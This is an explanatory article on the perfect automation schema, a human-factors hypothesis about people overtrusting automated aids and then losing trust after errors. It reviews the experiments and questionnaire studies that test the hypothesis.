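# The perfect automation schema: expecting flawless machines and its effect on trust

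## What is the perfect automation schema, and which experiments led to it?

The perfect automation schema is a hypothesis from human-factors psychology, the study of how people work with equipment. A schema is a set of beliefs about a kind of thing that a person holds before meeting any particular example. According to the hypothesis, people start out believing that an automated system is almost flawless, so they trust it too much. When they then see it make a mistake, their trust drops much further than the mistake warrants. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a paper on autonomy in space systems, contains the short version that now circulates, which is that people assume perfection and the resulting overtrust "erodes quickly with any error".

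Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, proposed the idea in 2002 with colleagues from Cameron, Appalachian State University and the US Army Research Laboratory. The Army was interested because it was giving its soldiers automated aids on the assumption, which did not always hold, that a soldier and a computer together would do better than either alone.

In this literature, an aid is a machine or a person that gives the user a recommendation and leaves the final decision to the user. Trust is the user's attitude towards the aid, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the act of following the aid's recommendation or handing the task over to it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe trust as guiding reliance but not fully determining it. For example, an operator with four other screens to watch may well follow an aid she thinks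 is rather poor.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave these errors their standard names in *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is relying on an aid when one would do better without it, and disuse is failing to rely on an aid that would improve one's performance.

Automation bias, a term from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, means using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. An example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer and chose the first beacon in the list of matches. That beacon was in Bogotá, dozens of miles behind them, and the aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain.

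### Trust in the aid against trust in oneself

A year before they named the schema, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) set out the theory behind it in *A Framework of Automation Use*. They treated the user and the computer as a small group, and drew on research into why groups of people get less done than they should. One source of trouble was automation bias, and another was reduced effort, since a person who thinks the machine will do the job may stop trying. The schema grew out of the rest of the framework, which deals with trust.

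Their main claim there is that whether a user relies on an aid depends on how its perceived reliability compares with her own, not on its perceived reliability alone. They called the result of this comparison the aid's perceived utility. An aid that is right 80% of the time is worth following for someone who is right 60% of the time, but not for someone who is right 95% of the time.

People can misjudge both sides of the comparison. They tend to overrate their own skill, underestimating how long their work will take and exaggerating their share in a joint success. Before they have any experience with a particular aid, they have only stereotypes to go on, and Dzindolet and colleagues thought the stereotype of a machine was very flattering. They called the resulting expectation that machines will outperform people the "bias toward automation". In a footnote, they distinguished it from automation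 bias, a mental shortcut that they expected people to take with a human adviser too.

In a hypothetical example, a user believes she is right on 85% of slides, and her aid is actually right on 90%. At first she expects the aid to be right on 99%, so she follows it. After she catches a few errors, her estimate falls to 80%. She now thinks the aid is less accurate than she is, so she stops using it and gets about ten fewer answers right over 200 slides. If she overestimates herself and her true rate is 75%, she gets thirty fewer right.

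If her estimate had fallen only to 86%, she would have kept following the aid as before. So under this theory, a small loss of trust may change what a person does when a large one doesn't, depending on whether it leaves her trusting the aid less than she trusts herself.

Disuse doesn't prove that trust in an aid has collapsed. In the same example, suppose her estimate of the aid falls only to its true accuracy, 90%, but she overestimates her own accuracy at 92%. She then stops using the aid, even though it is more accurate than she is and she has judged it correctly.

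Some older evidence supported the idea that people compare automation with themselves. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in the early 1990s, volunteers ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, controlling each of its three subsystems by hand or leaving it on automatic. Their choices corresponded to how they rated the automation against their own ability. One subsystem failed from time to time, but the volunteers rarely switched it between automatic and manual control, even after a failure. This counts against the view that people abandon a machine at its first mistake.

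### The soldier in the slides

Dzindolet and her colleagues tested their ideas with photographs of Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. Each student viewed about 200 slides of terrain on a computer, each for about three quarters of a second. Roughly half the slides contained a soldier in camouflage, who was easier to spot in some than in others. After each slide, the student answered whether the soldier was there and rated her confidence on a five-point scale.

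The aid was a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a person. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. In the experiments that led to the schema's second half, students saw this output only after they had committed to an answer, so it could not influence their choice.

After the last slide, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then made the choice that the experimenters wanted to study, which was whether to be paid for her own decisions or the detector's. The experimenters would pick ten slides at random and pay 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on them. The student then explained her choice in writing.

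Relying on the detector took no more effort than relying on oneself, so the design rules out laziness as an explanation. It also rules out automation bias, because the detector's output came late. The student's choice could still reflect how she judged the aid against herself, along with anything else she cared about when offered that choice, which turned out to include quite a lot.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) reported three experiments with this visual task, with nearly 275 students in all. One experiment dealt with expectations. Before showing any slides, the experimenters told some students that they would get the detector's answers as they worked, and others that they would get the answers of the previous participant, a fellow student rather than an expert. They told both groups that the aid was not perfect, then asked how many errors it would make over the 200 slides.

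On average, the students forecast 14.19 errors for the machine, or nearly 93% correct, and 46.17 for the human aid, or about 77% correct. Pure guessing would produce about 100 errors. The students expected more than three times as many errors from a person as from a machine, although nobody had given them any reason to think the machine was good. These forecasts are strong evidence against earlier researchers' reports that people start out with a low opinion of automation.

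Despite these expectations, most students did not let the machine's decisions determine their coupons. Dzindolet and colleagues found that even among students whose feedback showed that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose to be paid based on their own decisions. In a separate experiment by Moes and others, two thirds of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

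Dzindolet and colleagues found that the students favoured the machine over the person in questionnaires, yet were more likely to disuse the machine when choosing between relying on an aid and relying on themselves. This difference between the two kinds of aid is more surprising than a general preference for oneself would be.

### An explanation for a gap

They proposed the schema to close that gap. If people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, its errors surprise them, and so attract attention and stick in memory, whereas they expect a fellow student to make errors. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023) contains the same reasoning: people who expect near-perfect performance pay too much attention to the errors. As an invented example, suppose that the person and the machine each make 30 errors. Someone who forecast 46 for the person is pleasantly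 surprised. Someone who forecast 14 for the machine has seen it make about twice as many errors as expected, and may well conclude that the machine is worse than the person, even though both made the same number of errors.

The explanation is good and fits the forecasts, but Dzindolet and colleagues did not observe a schema in anyone. In the words of their abstract, they accounted for the discrepancy "by assuming" that people have one. They could not have measured it, because no questionnaire for it existed until Merritt and colleagues (2015) developed one in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. Each student also took part in only one of the three experiments, so the students who made the optimistic forecasts were not the ones who later chose not to rely on the detector. These data therefore cannot show whether the students with the highest expectations were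 the most disappointed.

The idea caught on regardless, and researchers now use it to explain why users underrate an aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), for instance, offers it as a possible reason people often underestimate imperfect automation.

A more direct test would be to change people's expectations and watch what they do. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, did roughly that with a simulated warehouse, where younger and older adults received packages and dispatched trucks with the help of an automated system. Slight differences in how the researchers described the system changed what people expected of it, which in turn changed how much they depended on it. The effect survived some early failures, then faded as people gained experience. That supports the first half of the schema, at least for the early stage of use,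 but the gradual fading looks rather different from the sharp drop at the first error that the second half predicts.

### What happens to trust after an error

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three more studies using the slides and the soldier, this time focusing on trust. The students first rated the detector as trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Of the early work, these studies come closest to showing the full decline from high trust to low.

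One reason a student might distrust a detector that makes fewer errors than she does is that some of its errors are obvious to her. It can miss a soldier standing in plain view, which looks stupid. When the detector is right and she is wrong, she can't know it unless someone tells her. She sees only a disagreement, and she will probably blame the machine. She therefore gets plenty of evidence against the detector and very little in its favour.

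Feedback can give a user some of the information that her own experience leaves out. Dzindolet and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, disuse fell when participants received feedback on the detector's superior performance, either after each slide or at the end.

If this account is right, the schema doesn't have to explain all of people's tendency to underrate automated advisers. Even a person with no special beliefs about machines would come to underrate an adviser if she could see its mistakes but not its successes.

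In the 2003 studies, students trusted the detector more and relied on it more when Dzindolet and colleagues told them why it might err. The explanation plausibly helped because a contrast detector looks for shapes, and a patch of shadow can have the shape of a man. Someone who knows this can attribute the error to shadows and still trust the detector elsewhere, while someone who doesn't may conclude that it is broken.

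Unfortunately, the explanation raised trust and reliance even when the detector was too unreliable to justify them. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the aid's actual reliability. By that standard, the explanation didn't help students with a bad detector, because it made them more comfortable with it.

### Advice before the decision, advice after it

In the experiments described so far, the students mostly relied on the automation too little (disuse). The schema is also supposed to explain overtrust, but the evidence for relying on automation too much (misuse) comes from a different procedure.

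In another experiment from the 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues used the same kind of slides but showed students the detector's output before they answered. Each group knew its detector's accuracy, which was 60%, 75% or 90%. The probability that a student erred was .27 when the detector was wrong, which the researchers counted as misuse, and .13 when it was right, which they counted as disuse. Students tended towards misuse at all three accuracy levels. When the output came after the answer, and students had to choose whether their own decisions or the detector's would earn the coupons, disuse was more common.

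The authors attribute the difference to automation bias, which can operate only if the advice arrives in time to serve as a shortcut. That seems plausible, but the two procedures also measure reliance differently. One measures it on each slide, through small shifts in the answers, and the other measures it once, through an explicit choice about money.

The advice clearly influenced people, but it is much less clear from the .27 that they gave it too much weight, at least for the students with the best detector. Anyone who gives an adviser any weight will err more often when the adviser errs, but a good adviser prevents more errors than it causes. A student who copied the 90% detector on every slide would get the worst possible score for misuse on this measure and still be right 90% of the time. Applying the two published rates to that detector gives about 14 errors per 100 slides, compared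 with 10 for the detector alone. This is a rough calculation, since the rates are estimates from signal detection theory and appear to pool all three groups.

Better evidence of misuse comes from monitoring tasks. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system handled a third, which they were supposed to monitor. They relied on the system too much when its reliability was constant, whether at 87.5% or 56.25%. With all three tasks running, they monitored it properly only when its reliability varied during the session. The overreliance disappeared when monitoring the automation was their only task.

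These people kept relying on a system that failed more than four times in ten. That is misuse, but it doesn't look much like the schema, because they had many chances to see errors and lose faith. Being busy seems to have mattered more than any belief in perfect machines.

The two halves of the hypothesis therefore rest largely on different procedures. People relied too much on the machine when its advice came first or when they were busy, and abandoned it when they had already answered and then had to choose between relying on themselves and relying on the machine. None of these experiments followed the same person from relying too much, through an error, to relying too little. The 2003 studies show something like that progression in trust, but trust is an attitude, and the framework gives reasons why behaviour need not follow it.

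### What the students said

The students' written reasons suggest other explanations for disuse. In one experiment, only 23% of participants justified disuse by saying they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves, the reason one would expect from the schema.

Among students whose feedback showed that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% explained that they would earn no more by relying on the aid. They were right, so choosing themselves was reasonable. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that they may have preferred to decide for themselves because it gave them a feeling of control, even if that feeling was an illusion.

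Other students felt they ought to rely on their own work. One wrote that being paid on her own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Someone who thinks this way could trust the detector completely and still turn it down.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguished appraisal errors, in which a person misjudges how good the options are, from action errors, in which she knowingly takes the option with the lower expected outcome. A person may also fail to notice that she has a choice. The perfect automation schema is a theory of appraisal errors. A student who gives up coupons for the sake of fairness has made an action error, if it is an error, and correcting her beliefs about machines would not change her mind.

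These motives are a good explanation for why students generally preferred to rely on themselves, including at least some of the 81% who turned down a detector that they knew to be better. They do less to explain why students turned down the machine more often than the human aid. Of the students with a human aid, 24 (44%) mentioned a moral obligation to rely on themselves, compared with only 9 (17%) of those with the machine. If duty were the main motive, students should have turned down the human aid more often. An inflated view of one's own skill doesn't explain much of the difference either, because it would count equally against both kinds of aid.

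## Can the schema be measured, and does it predict who loses trust after an error?

If the schema explains why trust falls so sharply after an error, people who hold it more strongly should lose more trust. Stephanie Merritt, a psychologist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, tested this with Jennifer Unnerstall, Deborah Lee and Kelli Huber in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. They divided the schema into two beliefs and, for each, wrote statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

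High expectations is the belief that automated systems perform very well. A typical statement is "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." All-or-none thinking is the belief that a system either works perfectly or does not work at all, as in "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported how much they trusted the aids. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the errors, but high expectations did not predict the loss. The correlation between the two beliefs was also surprisingly weak, at 0.05 in one sample and 0.38 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Merritt and her co-authors concluded that the two were probably separate things, and that all-or-none thinking alone came closest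 to the schema.

A belief about what an error means predicted the loss of trust, while high expectations did not. This changes the theory quite a lot, because Dzindolet and colleagues had reasoned that errors stand out when users expect very few of them, which implies that high expectations should predict the loss.

### Same expectations, different reactions

An example with made-up numbers shows how a person can hold one of the two beliefs without the other. Ann and Beth both expect a new aid to be right 97.5% of the time. Ann thinks of the aid's accuracy as an unknown number that is probably high, and she holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen the aid give 40 answers, 39 of them right. (Statisticians write this as a Beta(39, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 39/40.) When the aid makes an error, she counts 39 right answers out of 41 and now expects it to be right 95.1%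 of the time.

Beth thinks machines either work or don't. She gives a 95% chance that the aid is perfect and a 5% chance that it is broken, in which case it is right half the time. She therefore expects it to be right 97.5% of the time (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5), the same as Ann. But a perfect aid can't make an error, so after one error Beth concludes that the aid is broken, and her expectation falls to 50%. Ann's would fall that far only after 38 errors in a row.

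Beth doesn't need to believe that a working machine is perfect. If she thinks it is right 99.9% of the time, one error still lowers her trust from about 97% to about 52%, because a broken machine is much more likely to make errors.

Ann and Beth would give similar answers about how well they expect the aid to perform, but different answers to the statement about being "broken." So high expectations can be common, and trust can collapse in some people, without the expectations predicting whose trust collapses.

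A person with little experience of the machine can also show a large drop. Suppose Carol also expects 97.5%, but her belief carries the weight of only four past answers. One error takes her to 78%, even though she isn't an all-or-none thinker. Asking people whether they expect good performance doesn't reveal how firmly they expect it, so some of what looks like a schema could be inexperience.

Beth's all-or-none thinking about how machines fail may be reasonable for some machines. A pocket calculator that gets one sum wrong is probably broken, and its owner should probably throw it away. But the same thinking is a rather poor fit for a detector that occasionally mistakes a shadow for a soldier.

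### How good is the questionnaire?

In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) reused the questionnaire with 475 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that it performed poorly.

One problem was low internal consistency, the degree to which people who agree with one statement on a scale also agree with the others. The standard measure, alpha, was 0.69 for high expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none thinking. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, and Merritt and colleagues called both figures inadequate. They had already dropped the reverse-worded statements, which had also worked badly in 2015.

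The two beliefs also no longer looked separate. Their estimated correlation, after correcting for noise in people's answers, was 0.60, compared with 0.05 and 0.38 in the earlier samples. Because these estimates vary so much, it is hard to say whether the questionnaire measures one belief or two, and the answer may depend on who fills it in.

Under the standard formula for measurement noise, a scale with an alpha of 0.64 shrinks any correlation to the square root of 0.64, or 80%, of its true size. That could hide a weak relationship in a small sample, but not a strong one. So noise only partly explains why a study would find no relationship for all-or-none thinking.

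Respondents averaged 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking, on a scale with a midpoint of 3, so the typical respondent slightly disagreed with both. The same people averaged 3.92 on a scale of general willingness to trust machines. They seem to have trusted machines without thinking them perfect. The wording partly explains the low scores, since anyone who expects a machine to be right 93% of the time, as the students in the 2002 forecasts did, should disagree that it can "always" be counted on. Still, these averages suggest that only a minority of people hold the schema in its strict form, and that most hold a milder version.

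Gibson, Capiola and colleagues also thought the 2015 questionnaire was too inconsistent, so they wrote a replacement, the updated perfect automation schema scale. They selected the statements in one study and checked them in a second, and the new scale was reliable enough in both. But it was only about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it, and whether they endorsed its use.

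That is a little disappointing, but unsurprising given the formula above. Raising alpha from 0.65 to 0.85 would increase a correlation of 0.30 to only about 0.34, a difference that takes a very large sample to detect. A better questionnaire measures the schema more cleanly but doesn't change how much the schema matters.

Gibson and colleagues also describe the schema's second part differently, as low forgiveness after a system fails. Forgiveness is close to what the schema is supposed to explain. If people who said on a questionnaire that they don't forgive machines then lost more trust, the result would show that people know themselves fairly well, but it would not explain much about why they react that way. The 2015 statement about a machine being "broken" avoids this problem because it is about the machine, not the user's reaction.

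### How much people trust, and how much they lose

Three other studies seem to contradict the 2015 result. In two, people worked with a robot in a simulator. The third surveyed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of the aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into the ground. In all three, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, while all-or-none thinkers did not. These results suggest that the high-expectations half of the questionnaire is more useful, the opposite of what Merritt and her colleagues concluded.

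The findings conflict mostly because the researchers measured different things. The simulator and F-16 studies related the schema to how much people trusted a machine, while the 2015 studies related it to how much trust people lost. Ann and Beth would report the same trust in an aid until its first error. A survey taken just before that error would correctly find that trust is related to high expectations but not to all-or-none thinking, but it couldn't show which of them would give up on the aid afterward.

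High expectations may be little more than general trust in machines. In the 2019 sample, high expectations correlated 0.35 with willingness to trust machines, whereas all-or-none thinking correlated −0.04. We would expect people who trust machines in general to trust a particular one more.

The 2019 data also connect the schema to complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than one should. Merritt and colleagues asked respondents to imagine being very busy and say how often they would monitor machines such as a self-driving car they were riding in or the autopilot of a full passenger jet. People with higher expectations said they would check less often (a correlation of −0.25). For all-or-none thinking, the correlation was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

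This gives modest support to the first half of the schema, in which high expectations lead to too much trust. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the differences between people, and the answers were about imaginary situations. No one established how much checking would have been right, so some of those who planned to check less may have been sensible to do so.

One result fits this division less neatly. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) had 118 people work with a simulated security robot that scouted the route of a motorcade. At each of 24 street scenes, the robot reported whether it had found a threat, and participants rated their trust in that decision. All-or-none thinking was among the most robust predictors of lower trust, even though the ratings measured how much people trusted the robot, not how much trust they had lost.

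This may be because the robot sometimes appeared to be wrong. Lin and colleagues varied the signs of danger in the scenes, such as broken windows, and people trusted the robot less when its report didn't match what they saw. If someone thinks that one error means a machine is broken, a few mismatches could lower their trust for the rest of the session. Their average rating would then reflect both their initial trust and its later loss.

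Lin and colleagues describe an earlier study that fits this explanation. Its participants read short scenarios about robots but did not see the robots perform, and those who scored higher on the schema questionnaire tended to report more trust. But the two studies differ in many other ways. A better check would be to compare each person's ratings before and after the first apparent mistake.

### A robot that kept the money

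In *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Alarcon (2021) tracked trust over a five-round game. In each round, participants lent money to a partner, who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then repaid the participant. The partner behaved well for two rounds, let the participant down in the third and fourth, and behaved well again in the fifth.

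The letdown took one of three forms. In one version, the partner was incompetent, bumping into buildings and wandering to places with no boxes. In another, it performed well but broke its promise and kept most of the money. In the third, it went after red boxes, which earned money only for itself. The participant got back half of her loan in each case, so the versions differed only in the apparent reason for the loss.

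When the partner was a robot, all-or-none thinkers' ratings of its benevolence, meaning how far it had their interests at heart, fell more steeply. This is a second dataset in which all-or-none thinking goes with a loss of trust, but the theory is about a somewhat different loss. A robot that greedily collects red boxes is working properly. If all-or-none thinking means treating an error as a sign of a broken machine, it should show up first in judgments of the robot's competence.

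Alarcon says in the closing discussion that the schema also predicted changes in perceived ability, but the results section describes the effect only for benevolence. That effect could also be a chance finding. Two scales and three kinds of perception give six possible tests. If the schema had no real effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

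Most of the direct evidence that all-or-none thinking predicts who loses trust therefore comes from the two 2015 studies. Later papers can make this evidence look broader than it is. Merritt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Dzindolet had observed greater declines in trust among users with stronger schemas, but the 2002 experiments didn't measure anyone's schema.

### Collapse or good calibration?

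A large fall in trust isn't always a mistake. If an aid has become worse, its users should trust it less, and someone whose trust hardly changes is making a mistake.

In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), Vlad Pop, Auriel Shrewsbury and Francis Durso had 225 people search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with the help of an automated aid whose reliability varied. They also measured how far each person expected automation to be trustworthy, which is closer to high expectations than to all-or-none thinking. When the aid got worse, the trust of people with high expectations fell further than other people's, as the schema would predict, but it also rose further when the aid improved.

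The rise in trust is hard to reconcile with a collapse. If Beth strictly believes that machines are either perfect or broken, a run of correct answers shouldn't impress her much once she has decided that her aid is broken. She would put it down to luck. Pop and his co-authors' participants behaved more as if they were tracking how well the aid performed.

Alarcon interprets the same study less favourably, concluding that the schema helps people when reliability rises but can harm them when it seems to fall. That would be right if their trust fell too far. But if the aid really had become less reliable, a bigger drop in trust may have been appropriate.

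Users whose trust is more sensitive to a drop in reliability may be better calibrated, or they may be overreacting. If an aid's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, one user might lower her estimate from 90% to 88%, another to 81%, and a third to 50%. The second and third users are both more sensitive than the first, but only the second is well calibrated, and the third's estimate is now further from the truth than the first's. To distinguish calibration from overreaction, researchers need to compare each person's fall in trust with the fall in reliability.

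When Pop and his colleagues manipulated what people believed had caused the aid's errors, the difference between those with high and low expectations disappeared. Pop had earlier traced that difference to people with high expectations blaming errors on the situation instead of the automation, in *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation* (2013), a thesis with 176 participants doing the same kind of task.

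A screener who blames a missed knife on a cluttered bag can rely on the aid for tidy bags and look harder at cluttered ones. Blaming the situation can therefore help people adjust their trust instead of keeping it high whatever happens, as an excuse for the machine might.

If so, people's reaction to an error depends partly on what they know about its cause, which a designer can change much more easily than a lifelong belief about machines. But an explanation of the cause probably has to help people predict which answers will be wrong. Otherwise, it may just make them trust a poor aid more, as in Dzindolet's 2003 experiments.

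## Are machines forgiven less than people when they make a mistake?

The questionnaire studies compare people who hold the schema strongly with people who hold it weakly. The original hypothesis also compares trust in machines with trust in people, and it has three parts: people start out trusting a machine more than they trust a person, they lose trust in the machine when it makes an error, and they lose more trust than they would in a person who made the same error. Only the last part is about forgiveness, meaning how little trust falls after an error and how readily it returns. It is also the hardest to test, because the experiment needs a human aid that makes the same mistakes as the machine.

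### Trust falls faster than it rises

There is good evidence that errors lower trust in a machine, and that one error lowers trust more than one correct answer raises it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after each question in a memory test. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then answered 40 questions, each asking which of two pictures they had seen before. For each question, participants chose a picture, saw which one an automated aid recommended, and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

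A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, depending on how the participant's own answers turned out, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. So an error changed trust roughly three times as much as a success. Someone who simply kept count of how often the aid was right would react in much the same way. If she expects it to be right three times out of four, an error moves her estimate three times as far as a correct answer does, and if she expects nine out of ten, nine times as far. The aids in this experiment were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, so a ratio of about three isn't evidence that people are harsh on machines.

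Other results suggest that participants were not simply counting the aid's errors. When a participant first picked the right picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one, her trust fell by 5.0 points if her final answer was wrong but by only 3.7 if it was right, even though the aid had made the same error in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out.

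Trust didn't collapse either. Participants whose aid was right only 70% of the time rated their trust in it at about 57 after the last question, compared with 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The experimenters had told everyone that the aid was imperfect, which may have helped maintain trust.

Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson found in 2006 that people lose more trust in automation when it fails at something humans find easy. Missing a soldier in plain view is that kind of error, but a student would probably also think less of a colleague who missed him. Neither finding shows that people forgive machines less than they forgive other people, since both could come from how people react to errors in general.

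### The same advice from a colleague and from a machine

In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) gave people the same advice under different labels. They ran three online experiments, with final samples of 281, 268 and 274 people. In the first, participants decided on loan applications. In the second, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was suspiciously bright. In the third, they estimated how much of the material in a chemical container was reactive by judging the share of orange pixels in an image.

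Each participant got recommendations from an AI that used neural networks, a decision support system (a conventional program with a fixed algorithm), or an experienced colleague. The researchers told everyone that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. Each person then made the final decision on ten cases.

For half of the participants, all ten recommendations were right. For the other half, the seventh was obviously wrong. In the loan experiment, the adviser recommended a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt. In the X-ray experiment, it put the bright area at 8% when it was really 59%. After the tenth case, everyone rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100. These are the averages from Rieger and colleagues:

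| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| X-rays | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Chemical plant | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |

People trusted the colleague most in all three experiments, the reverse of what the schema predicts. The error lowered trust, though in the loan experiment the difference (81.48 without the error, 77.71 with it) fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers did not find in any of the experiments that people forgave the colleague more readily than the machines.

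That last result is weaker than it looks. Participants rated their trust only once, after three more correct recommendations, so a sharp fall followed by a quick recovery would barely have shown up in the ratings. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had copied the wrong recommendation exactly, about one in six of those who saw it, because they couldn't tell overtrust from inattention. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the loan experiment could easily have missed an extra loss of trust in machines of up to eight points, twice the average loss from the error. Three experiments with the same result make a large difference between machines and people unlikely, but a small one could still exist.

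A more basic problem is that the researchers described every adviser as more than 90% reliable. Dzindolet proposed that a machine's errors stand out because people expected fewer of them. If participants expected equally few errors from the colleague and the machines, her explanation predicts that they would forgive both equally. In the loan experiment, participants did rate the advisers as about equally reliable. So these experiments suggest that the label "machine" alone doesn't make people much less forgiving, but they provide little evidence about what happens when people expect more of the machine.

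### Trusting someone more without thinking him more accurate

In the loan experiment, people trusted the colleague more, but they didn't think he was more reliable, and they didn't follow his recommendations more closely. A colleague may have to answer for a bad loan, and one possible reason for the extra trust is that people thought he took responsibility for his advice. On a seven-point scale, they rated him 5.08 for this, against 3.66 for the AI and 3.40 for the decision support system.

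A follow-up study counts somewhat against this reading. Roesler, Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Trust towards human vs. automated agents*, gave 181 people a questionnaire that measures several parts of trust separately, including performance and transparency. Having a human adviser mostly affected the performance part. This suggests that the extra trust is related to how well people think the adviser does the job, even if this doesn't always show up when they are asked directly about reliability.

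The reliability ratings also fit poorly with the schema. On average, participants put their adviser's reliability at about 85% for loans, 77% for X-rays and 75% for the chemical plant, when the true figure was 90% or 100%. Part of the gap arises because nobody can rate a perfect adviser above 100%, but people who assume that machines are flawless would have given higher estimates.

Rieger and colleagues then asked participants whether they would like to be judged themselves by such an adviser alone, and the preference reversed. For loans, the average willingness on a scale from 1 to 7 was 2.79 for a human judge, 3.68 for an AI and 3.93 for a decision support system. In the X-ray experiment, only the decision support system was clearly preferred to the human. In the chemical plant experiment, where participants imagined living near the storage site, only the AI was.

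The researchers suggest that people being assessed care most about fairness and think of machines as less biased. That seems plausible, but these averages are all below the midpoint of 4, so participants weren't keen on any of the three as their only judge. Still, the reversal makes it hard to speak of a single attitude towards machines, since the same person may prefer a human adviser when she is the banker and a machine when she is the applicant.

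### An expert, an AI and a novice

The Berlin group's next experiment addressed several of these weaknesses. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) again used a simulated X-ray task, but this time the adviser was an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant received perfect advice, then advice with errors, then perfect advice again, so the researchers could track how trust formed, fell and recovered in the same people.

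Forgiveness did not differ between the expert, the AI and the novice. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and ranked their reliability in the same order.

This is a better test of Dzindolet's explanation than the 2022 experiments, because here people did think that some advisers were more reliable than others. If errors reduce trust most when people expect few of them, the expert should have lost the most trust and the novice the least. Rieger and colleagues found no such difference.

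In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use the title phrase to describe their result. People trusted an AI less than a human expert throughout, but the drop in trust after a failure and the slow recovery looked the same for both.

The ranking may also reconcile the new results with the old ones. The human aid in 2002 was a fellow student with no special skill at finding soldiers. If people place machines between novices and experts, that would explain why Dzindolet's students expected more of the machine than of their peer, and why Rieger's participants trusted the experienced colleague more than the machine. Javier Lerch, Michael Prietula and Carol Kulik had already found in 1997 that people trust machines more than humans only when the humans are novices.

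Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, tested the role of expertise more directly. Their participants chose a route for a military convoy with advice from a human and a machine at the same time, and the researchers varied how expert each one sounded. People leaned towards the human, and preferred the machine only when it was described as far more expert. So expertise matters a lot, but it doesn't seem to fully explain whose advice people favour.

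Other studies find that people initially favor machines even when the human alternative isn't a novice. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants who had to delegate a decision chose an algorithm over another person 66% of the time, although they knew the two were equally accurate. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors rated diagnostic advice more highly when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human radiologist. All of that advice was correct, so the study can't show how the doctors would have reacted to a mistake. Together, these results make it hard to defend any general rule about whether people or machines start with more trust, including the Berlin group's.

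### What the comparison with novices leaves unexplained

The human aid was a novice, which may explain why Dzindolet's students expected more of the machine than of a fellow student. But it also makes their behavior harder to explain, because Dzindolet and colleagues found that students were more likely to disuse the machine than the human aid. A student who thinks the machine is the better adviser should rely on it more.

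In the 2023 experiment, people forgave the AI about as much as they forgave a human novice. The perfect automation schema implies that they would lose more trust in the machine after an error.

The two experiments may not contradict each other, because the aid in 2002 could be wrong on many slides, whereas the Berlin participants saw errors between two stretches of perfect advice. A person could forgive an AI as readily as a novice for a few errors, but lose patience with the AI sooner if the errors continued. The measures also differed, since the choice about money in 2002 depended on more than trust.

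So the comparison with novices handles the students' forecasts well and leaves the greater disuse of machines without an explanation.

### Algorithm aversion

Separate research seems to support the view that people forgive machines less. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion for their finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when the human alternative is worse. The perfect automation schema is a belief that might explain this behavior.

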